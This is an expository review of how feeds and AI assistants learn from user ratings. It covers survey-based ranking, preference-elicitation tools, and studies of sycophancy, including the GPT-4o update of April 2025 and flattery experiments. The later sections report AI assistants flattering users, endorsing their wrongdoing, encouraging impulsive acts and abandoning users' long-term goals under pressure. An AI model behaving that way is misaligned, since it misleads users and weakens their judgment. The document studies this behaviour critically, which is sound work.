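*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Platforms can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users produces most of the clicks. They can also use surveys to ask about things that a click doesn't reveal. For example, someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the show, the singer or the dress.

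Surveys interrupt people, so platforms use them sparingly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shows a survey on about 0.5 percent of video views. Users respond to fewer than 2 percent of those surveys, which leaves fewer than 100 answers per million views, so the platform has to predict how everyone else would have answered.

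Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen Facebook viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and reduces their five-point answers to yes or no. Meta trains a small model to predict the answer, partly from the main system's predictions of likes, shares and so on, and adds its output as another term in the formula that ranks videos.

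Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, give an exact rule for a similar system built at Meta. Their survey asks how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, then:

- if p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount α
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)
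- otherwise, the score stays the same

Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.5 (these values and the scores below are invented):

| Video | Score from other signals | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 1.02 |

The survey reverses the order here because the original scores were close. If the celebrity clip had started at 1.10, it would have stayed on top.

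### What the survey questions measure

Kuaishou's survey asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li and colleagues say it is meant to capture the immediate experience of a video rather than longer-term interests or values. A late-night viewer might truthfully answer yes for every video and still wish they had gone to bed. A question about a single video doesn't cover regret about the whole session.

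The question about returning concerns behavior further in the future, but it asks what people expect to do, which may differ from what they want to do. A viewer who expects to stay up late watching again could truthfully answer "very likely" even if they would rather not. In Bakhshi and colleagues' tests, adding the answer to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that return visits reveal what users find valuable, although the worth of one video may matter too little to affect whether someone returns the next day.

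Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes "you" angry and whether it would make "people" angry. They also found that most answers on five-point scales are fours and fives, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Several platforms had tried different wordings to find a question whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial change to its ranking.

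### Few and biased answers

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 viewers are glad they watched a video and 1,000 regret it, but the first group answers 2 percent of surveys and the second 1 percent. The platform receives 20 positive answers and 10 negative ones, and concludes that two-thirds of viewers were glad.

Meta corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, as do Bakhshi and colleagues. If the regretful viewers in the example were all new users, each new user's answer would count double and the estimate would be right. But if the two groups had the same ages, locations and viewing habits, the platform could not tell whose answers to weight more heavily. People too absorbed to notice a survey may be the ones whose System 1 is in control.

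A survey's design can also exclude people. Kuaishou's survey appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it collects no answers from people who skip a video at once. Bakhshi and colleagues' survey can follow any video, even one that was skipped.

The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation. Meta reports that when its new model classifies a video as matching a user's interests, it is right 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the rule it replaced.

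### Retention, quality and time spent

In 2024 several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, meaning that people kept using the platform. But Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies have since published results from randomised tests, in which some users received a feed that included survey predictions:

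| | Meta (Facebook Reels) | Li and colleagues (Kuaishou, two settings) | Bakhshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Increased | +0.04% in both | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| Engagement | +5.2% in total | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Like rate +0.17%, skip rate −0.19% |
| Survey answers | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | – |
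| Quality | Rule violations −0.3% | – | Reported content −1.4%, negative feedback −1.5% |

Survey predictions can improve people's ratings without reducing engagement, at least in systems that companies chose to write about. The effects on retention are tiny, but on a platform with a billion users they could affect many people.

The increases in watch time don't show that users are better off, because a more moreish feed can also cause them, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Li and colleagues include time in the app among their measures of user satisfaction, as does *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later paper on correcting bias in satisfaction data. That paper reports gains on every measure in a week-long test. The changes in survey answers are better evidence, but they concern what the systems were trained to predict.

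The tests were also short, lasting seven days at Kuaishou and 14 in Bakhshi and colleagues' study. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a short test would have given the wrong answer. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, a change that mainly affected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, and watch time had fallen by 0.5 percent after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

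Broader benefits are harder to detect. Changes in ranking typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and most don't noticeably affect users' overall satisfaction with a platform.

### Controls and written instructions

At most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. This doesn't prove that the rest are content. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35 percent left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure is a clean measure of what people want, because many people keep whatever setting they are given.

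Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts dislike. Adding the model to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. This fits Shirali's theoretical result that an easy-to-use "not for me" button helps users steer a feed. But people also use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts to hide them from others.

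Platforms have recently tried to make controls easier to use. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics based on their activity and lets them change it, according to Social Media Today. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* described plans to let users open this list with a gesture in the feed. YouTube users can create custom feeds by typing a description of what they want to watch. They can keep up to eight at a time, according to Social Media Today.

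On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of asking for podcasts and asking for fewer posts about a TV show the user hasn't finished. Unlike most survey answers, these requests change what the user sees. But someone who wants to see fewer posts about dieting or gambling may not want to say so publicly.

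Language models can apply such instructions in at least two ways. In *PILOT* (2025), a research system, the model translates a request into filters and weights that the user can inspect, pause or edit, and an ordinary ranking program uses them to rank posts. Other systems have the model read each post and score it against the user's description. This takes more computation, but it can handle requests that are hard to express as a filter, such as "light humour is fine if the facts are clear".

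### Compass: prompts to reflect while scrolling

To use most controls, people have to notice that something is wrong with the feed, remember that a setting exists and go and find it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried bringing the questions to the user instead. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. It works in three steps:

1. **Creating a preference.** The user names a kind of content, such as scientific fun facts, and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". Compass also makes suggestions. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also shows occasional summaries of what the user has been watching.
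2. **Revising it.** A language model expands the name into a list of the kinds of video it covers, and Compass compares each upcoming video with the list. If the match is uncertain, it asks the user whether the video belongs. A user who says yes to a clip about human culture will find culture added to the list of fun facts.
3. **Acting on it.** Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it finds matching videos and then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube's algorithm is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.

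The user's preference therefore never becomes a term in YouTube's formula. It reaches the ranking as engagement that the user did not perform.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people, whom they recruited through personal contacts and word of mouth. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to write and update their preferences on a separate page and press a button to realign the feed. Participants completed up to five half-hour sessions on a computer over ten days. These differences between the groups were statistically significant:

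| | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 59% | 21% |
| Revisions to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Compass users also gave higher ratings for how purposefully they scrolled and how well they had spent their time, but neither difference was significant. The groups did not differ in how aware they felt of what they were watching. Barua and colleagues nevertheless conclude, mainly from interviews with participants, that Compass led to more purposeful use. A trial this small could easily miss a real improvement, and it could also find a false one by chance. With four ratings compared, there is up to a one-in-five chance that at least one difference would be significant even if Compass affected none of them. The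 result for control (p = 0.032) is therefore suggestive at best.

The difference in revisions is much larger, with 92 by Compass users and one by the other group. Of the 92, 73 were made in the feed, where only Compass users received prompts, so the total mostly shows that people will answer a quick question when asked. The remaining 19 are more informative, because both groups had a page where they could make them. The prompts may have reminded people that they could change their preferences. One person in the other group forgot about the system and described it as "out of sight, out of mind".

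Most of the preferences were about topics, such as New York restaurants or the Champions League. Few participants mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. A late-night viewer who used Compass to fill the feed with favourite subjects could therefore end up staying up even later.

### An interview about the ideal feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned people before they saw any posts. The researchers suspected that most people leave out things that matter to them when they describe an ideal feed. For instance, someone who wants American football might ask for sports news and receive mostly soccer.

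In this system, a language model interviews the user in three stages. It asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what the posts should be like, including their tone and what to avoid. It offers examples, and after each answer the user rates the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then writes a detailed specification, which the user can correct. A language model removes irrelevant posts and then gives each remaining post a quality score between 0 and 1. The feed ranks posts by this score alone, without considering engagement.

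Popowski and colleagues tested the system with 400 Americans and up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed unaided. Half then took the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with the help of a list of things to consider. Participants rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, without labels to show which was which, and then said which feed they preferred:

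| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with a list of considerations | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feeds was significant, but the preference for the feeds written with the list was not. People also liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50 percent in the feeds they had described unaided. Some people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

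The interview may have changed people's preferences as well as uncovering them. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Interviewed participants also judged the posts in their first feed more harshly than those who had used the list. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them think harder about what they wanted, and conclude that people often construct preferences during such a conversation instead of recalling them. If so, a different interviewer might have produced a different "ideal" feed for the same person.

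### Failing to ask and failing to deliver

In an earlier pilot with 102 people, participants added many preferences during the interview and approved the longer specifications. They liked 67 percent of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 60 percent in the feed they had described unaided. Yet they were almost evenly split on which feed they preferred, with 40 percent choosing the interview feed and 38 percent choosing the unaided one.

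Popowski and colleagues think the preferences were real but the system weighed them badly. One person had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life, learn and discover new places. By the end of the interview, the specification was mostly about fashion. The person preferred the first feed because it had more positive posts. A short description gives priority to the few things it mentions, and that priority can disappear in a long one.

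This was partly because the pilot interview did not ask how important each preference was. But some of the disappointment arose because the system failed to act on the preferences it had elicited. Eight people complained of irrelevant posts in their interview feeds. For four of them, the system had scored those posts much lower than the posts in the other feed, which suggests that it had run out of posts that met the stricter requirements. A larger supply of posts might have helped these people, but a better interview would not have.

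The researchers added the importance ratings after the pilot, and in the main study people did prefer the interview feeds. But the researchers also changed the interviewer's instructions, and only about 50 people took the interview in the pilot, so the improvement could be due to something other than the ratings, or to chance.

One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to have people judge whether a post fits a preference they have written. Participants in the Compass study made 408 such judgements about videos from their own feeds. Given one video that fitted a preference and one that didn't, Compass's method would score the fitting one higher about 84 to 88 percent of the time, depending on whether it also had example videos. Its matching was therefore good but not perfect, regardless of the quality of the preferences themselves.

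Scoring posts one at a time is also a problem because some wishes concern the feed as a whole. One Compass user expected roughly equal amounts of each chosen topic and didn't get them. Popowski and colleagues' system couldn't balance topics either. Even if a person clearly asks for one article about a scandal but not ten, a system that gives every such article the same high score will still show all ten.

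### Whether people stick to what they ask for

Some requests may be aspirational. For example, people may ask for documentaries because they would like to be someone who watches them, but then scroll past them. Neither study can show how common this is, because the interview study measured people's reactions in a single session and nobody used Milli and colleagues' re-ranked Twitter feed.

The Compass trial is slightly more informative. Videos that matched people's requests made up 49 percent of the feed and 59 percent of the watch time, so people seem to have watched what they asked for longer than the rest. But some requests, such as a football fan asking for more football, don't involve resisting temptation. A harder test would study preferences that conflict with people's habits and run for longer than ten days, as the 12-week experiment with screen-time limits did.

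People's behaviour still influences the ranking. A "Dear Algo" request lasts three days, but Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes a Meta speaker as saying that if users engage with many of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. YouTube similarly adds videos watched in a custom feed to the user's watch history, which may affect the main feed. Someone who asks for science but then watches celebrity clips will probably keep getting celebrity clips. In both systems, a request has a lasting effect mainly if the user's behaviour agrees with it.

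Compass counteracts this by playing and liking videos on the user's behalf whenever the feed drifts, which it did about 21 times per person during the trial. People in the other group had to press a button to realign their feeds after the initial set-up. They pressed it fewer than two times each on average, although their feeds matched their preferences less well.

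## Evidence from AI assistants trained on immediate approval

Users of an AI assistant describe what they want in every message, so the assistant has less need than a feed to guess it from clicks. But its developers still have to decide which replies are good. They rely largely on ratings people give soon after reading, though a person who rates a reply honestly may think worse of it a month later.

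### Why ratings reward what pleases now

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and fine on its own, but several weeks of such replies may keep the person from assessing the situation honestly. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this.

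If a developer waits to see how things turn out, it is hard to tell which reply was responsible for the outcome, because by then the person has read many replies and much else has happened in their life. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem.

An invented example shows how hard it can be to detect the long-term effect of a single reply. A student asks for help with algebra 100 times in a term, and the assistant can reply with a full solution or a hint. Students approve of 80 percent of the solutions and 60 percent of the hints. But each hint raises the chance of passing the exam by 0.2 percentage points, from 60 percent with no hints to 80 percent with 100. The table shows roughly how much data a developer would need to detect each difference by the usual standards for a trial (5 percent significance and 80 percent power).

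| What the developer compares | Difference | Data needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | 80% against 60% approve | 80 ratings |
| Exam results after changing one reply | 60.2% against 60% pass | 940,000 students |
| Exam results after changing all 100 replies | 80% against 60% pass | 80 students |

The developer could therefore compare two whole assistants by their results, but would have to wait a term and still wouldn't know which replies had helped. Ratings provide a score for each reply almost at once, so training tends to rely on them.

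Another possible signal is whether the user comes back, though this takes longer to observe than a rating. Agarwal and colleagues' model of feeds treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. But people may return to an assistant because it agrees with them. Anderson and colleagues also point out that retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the assistant less.

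### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and found that it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users or agreed with them without good reason. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

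OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies with several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

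OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how two harmless-looking additions might have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two added signals, based on users' reactions, each give the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and each has a weight of 0.3.

| Signals in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
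|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and one user signal | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Main signal and both user signals | 1.10 | 1.14 |

A developer who tested either addition separately would see the candid reply win. With both, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

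Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trial results looked good, and to giving testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback.

OpenAI says only that the thumbs data likely played a role, and it changed several things at once. Its account also includes no evidence that the people who liked the update in the trial later changed their minds. The case is clearer evidence about the release process, because OpenAI's testers warned it and it let users' approval outweigh the warning.

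### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice about their conflicts with others. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did this 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum, in all of which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

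The models responded to 6,560 statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour. Among replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, the average endorsement rate was 47 percent. The median model gave such a clear reply to only 1,432 of the statements.

In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models they tested between March and August 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, three Llama models, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model.

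Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects on users. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. The table shows how people's answers differed when the assistant took their side:

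| | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

Training on people's ratings or intentions to return would therefore have favoured the assistant that made them less willing to apologise. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

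Many participants described the flattering assistant as objective or fair. Their mistake resembles a false belief more than a lapse of self-control, since they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over good advice the way a dieter might choose a donut. The experiments measured dependence only as participants' intention, after one session, to use the assistant again. They did not check later whether participants regretted taking its advice.

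The effect is harder to interpret because the comparison group's assistant was critical rather than neutral. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral assistant because people often read neutral replies as approval. But criticism may have made people more apologetic, which would explain some of the difference. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

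*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, in a test with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but this result is a reason to think the critical assistant contributed to the earlier finding.

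### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those with the other two assistants, and this feeling grew slightly over time. They also found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice.

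But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral assistant, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 respectively on a 7-point scale. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because people began to feel almost as well understood by the assistant as by their friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, but ratings of individual conversations would not have revealed it.

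In another study, 500 people had short conversations with all three types of assistant, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was the most popular, and 54.6 percent chose it. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. Participants made this choice in the moment, and the researchers did not also ask them to choose an assistant in advance for their next difficult decision, which would have shown whether their preferences depended on timing.

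### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests with it. Two or three weeks later, about 95 percent of the participants answered further questions about what had happened since the conversation.

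| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being straight after the chat | Slightly lower than in the control group | – |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No detectable difference | – |

People seemed just as ready to follow advice with serious consequences. More than 60 percent reported following advice that a language model had classified as high-stakes. When GPT-4o had access to information about the person, the share who reported following its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher, but no better than in the control group.

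People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who did not, and this was also true when the advice was about hobbies. A developer therefore can't assume from this difference that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The experiment had no control group without a conversation, so both kinds of conversation could have helped. Three weeks may also be too short for career advice to show results, and one conversation is a small part of anyone's month. Still, the result is a reason not to count advice as a success just because people followed it, a mistake the developer of a well-meaning assistant could easily make.

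In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare language models' advice with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models higher both overall and for effectiveness. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

People's reactions to an assistant may also change as they use it more. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant every day for five days. Some assistants remembered earlier conversations, some had information from a survey, and some had neither. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed more than its access to personal information did. Ratings of a first conversation may therefore be a poor guide even to ratings of the fifth.

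### Holding on to a long-term goal

None of these experiments gave the assistant a clear conflict between what a user wanted now and what they wanted later. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a test for this called GoalPref-Bench. It contains 250 scenarios written by GPT-4o, each with a long-term goal and an immediate preference that interferes with it. For example, a user wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme workouts to a gradual increase in difficulty.

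In the main test, one copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended the long-term goal. A second copy played the user and argued for the immediate preference over ten rounds. There were three versions:

- The adviser knew nothing about the user.
- The adviser had a short description of the user's background and personality.
- The adviser had the description, and the user also argued from invented personal experiences.

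After each round, another model judged whether the adviser was still supporting the goal. Kelley and Riedl found that the adviser became less likely to support it in later rounds. The description alone made no significant difference, but they estimate that the odds of the adviser siding with the immediate preference were about 4.6 times as high with the personal stories as with generic arguments. For example, a 5 percent chance would rise to about 20 percent.

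The scenarios specify which wish is the user's real goal. A real user's personal experience might be a good reason for the adviser to change its advice. For example, someone who says they gave up every gradual fitness plan within a week has given the adviser relevant information, even if they are also making an excuse. The test would count an adviser that responded sensibly to this information as having abandoned the goal. The test also used a simulated user, who could not get injured or regret anything.

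Whether information about a user makes models more compliant seems to depend on the task. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 3 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1. When the models had a description of the user, their replies to ordinary requests for advice were generally more sympathetic but more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, the same kind of information made them more open to the user's opinion.

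### Whether a model can adopt a user's patience

An assistant could also misjudge how much a user cares about the future. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums of money at different dates. They calculated a discount factor from the point where a model switched to the later payment. For example, a model that is indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a four-week discount factor of 19/20, or 0.95.

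The researchers then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The factor could change by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to focus on the future, while Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time.

Both successful models were built to reason before answering, which may explain the difference, but two models are not much evidence. The test also required models to answer a question about cents with only a number, so a model could fail it and still give good advice about a pension. A single discount factor also can't capture present bias.

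Financial advice is a more practical test. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that the economist Taha Choukhmane found that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. Stanford's business school reports that most simulated users over 30 who followed such advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than a million dollars. About 40 percent of the real people who had written the questions had less than $10,000 saved.

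A model trained partly on people's approval therefore does not always favour the present. But someone asking for a financial plan is usually not facing an immediate temptation to spend, and even present-biased people tend to be patient then. A harder test would be how the assistant responds when the same person asks on payday for help justifying an expensive purchase.

The models tested in GoalPref-Bench, the patience test and Cheng and colleagues' work all date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released several new generations, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The experiments on users may hold up better because they concern how people respond to flattery, whichever model produces it.

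### Training on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it or switch modes at any time.

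They suggest three kinds of training signal, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Signs within a single reply.** Developers could reward replies that encourage users to consider another person's perspective, or that offer sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
2. **Predicted outcomes.** A model could learn to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and developers could use its predictions to reward individual replies.
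3. **Comparisons of whole conversations.** Developers could ask people later how things had gone, and favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret or greater clarity.

The second method addresses the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a model estimates a 50 percent chance that a user will be glad, a month later, to have had a conversation. The estimate falls to 45 percent after a soothing reply, then rises to 60 percent after a searching question. The two replies would receive rewards of −5 and +15, which add up to the change over the whole conversation. Each reply would get its own score without anyone rating it. But the scores are only as good as the predictions, and developers would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

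Regret, for example, can be misleading. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more confident that they had been right. If that confidence lasted, the flattered people might report less regret a month later than people who had received honest criticism, and training an assistant to minimize reported regret would then reward flattery.

Anderson and colleagues respond to several other objections. Some people may find a challenging assistant intrusive, so the mode would be optional. Follow-up surveys are noisy and could invade people's privacy, so participation would be voluntary and developers would collect as little data as possible. Anderson and colleagues add that engagement and retention are also imperfect measures, and that companies already optimise for them without checking their long-term effects.

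Another objection is that developers could solve the problem with better instructions and settings instead of new training. This has some support, since Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical just by having it begin its reply with "wait a minute". Anderson and colleagues answer that such measures would keep conflicting with a model's training if that training still rewarded immediate approval.

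When the mode is optional, sophisticated users have a reason to choose the coach, but naive users, who may need it more, do not. Someone who chose the coach on Sunday can also switch to the concierge on Thursday night, just as many participants in the phone experiment extended their own time limits. Users could choose in advance to have a short waiting period before a switch takes effect. Anderson and colleagues don't test any version of their proposal, so its effects on users are unknown.

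### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

Kelley and Riedl cite the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 when they argue that a helpful assistant must learn to balance a user's conflicting goals. OpenAI's promise about time on site addresses a different risk, because a model with no tendency to prolong conversations could still give in to a user's immediate preference after a few rounds of argument.

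A developer that promises to benefit users must also decide which of their preferences determine what counts as a benefit. If someone enjoys a two-hour conversation with an assistant at midnight but regrets it in the morning, the developer has to decide whether the conversation benefited them before applying the principle.

The GPT-4o case is evidence that a good principle may not be enough to prevent sycophancy, because the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged it when OpenAI released the update.

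### Assistants that act for their users

An assistant that shops or manages a calendar must often choose between a user's latest request and an earlier plan. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave explicit instructions priority over implied ones, and later instructions priority over earlier ones from the same person. Favoring the later instruction is sensible when people correct a mistake or learn something new, but it also means that a request made under temptation overrides an earlier instruction meant to prevent it.

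Suppose that on Sunday a user tells a scheduling assistant to keep Friday morning free so that they can finish a paper. On Thursday night, they ask it to book brunch for Friday at ten. They may have finished the paper early, or they may be putting it off. The assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a good reason. With invented costs of 5 for wrongly booking brunch, 10 for wrongly refusing and 1 for bothering the user with a question, the expected costs are:

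| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Book brunch | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Keep the morning free | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask first | 1 |

Asking is best here. If the restaurant allowed free cancellation, the loss from a mistaken booking might be only 1, and booking at once would have an expected loss of 0.4. Assistants therefore have more reason to check before making a nonrefundable purchase or sending an email than before making a change they can easily undo.

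The calculation assumes that the user's answer will reveal whether they have a good reason. "Have you finished the paper?" might reveal this, but "Are you sure?" probably would not, because a user who is tempted on Thursday night will say yes. The assistant could instead hold a table and ask for confirmation in the morning, although brunch would then be even closer. A user who expected this problem could tell the assistant on Sunday to refuse such requests unless the paper was finished. That instruction would be a commitment device, but it would be useless if the assistant always followed the latest request.

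The evidence on assistants that act for users is indirect, since the experiments described here tested only conversation and advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the people who received personal advice did not report following it. They had time to think before acting, which users don't have when an assistant completes a purchase within seconds of the request.

Memory could help an assistant keep track of earlier plans, but it could also supply reasons to drop them. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In GoalPref-Bench, personal stories weakened the adviser's support for the long-term goal the most. A designer could reduce this risk by storing a plan separately from the rest of the conversation history, along with the date, the user's reason for it and whether they wanted to be held to it.

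## Arguments over which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

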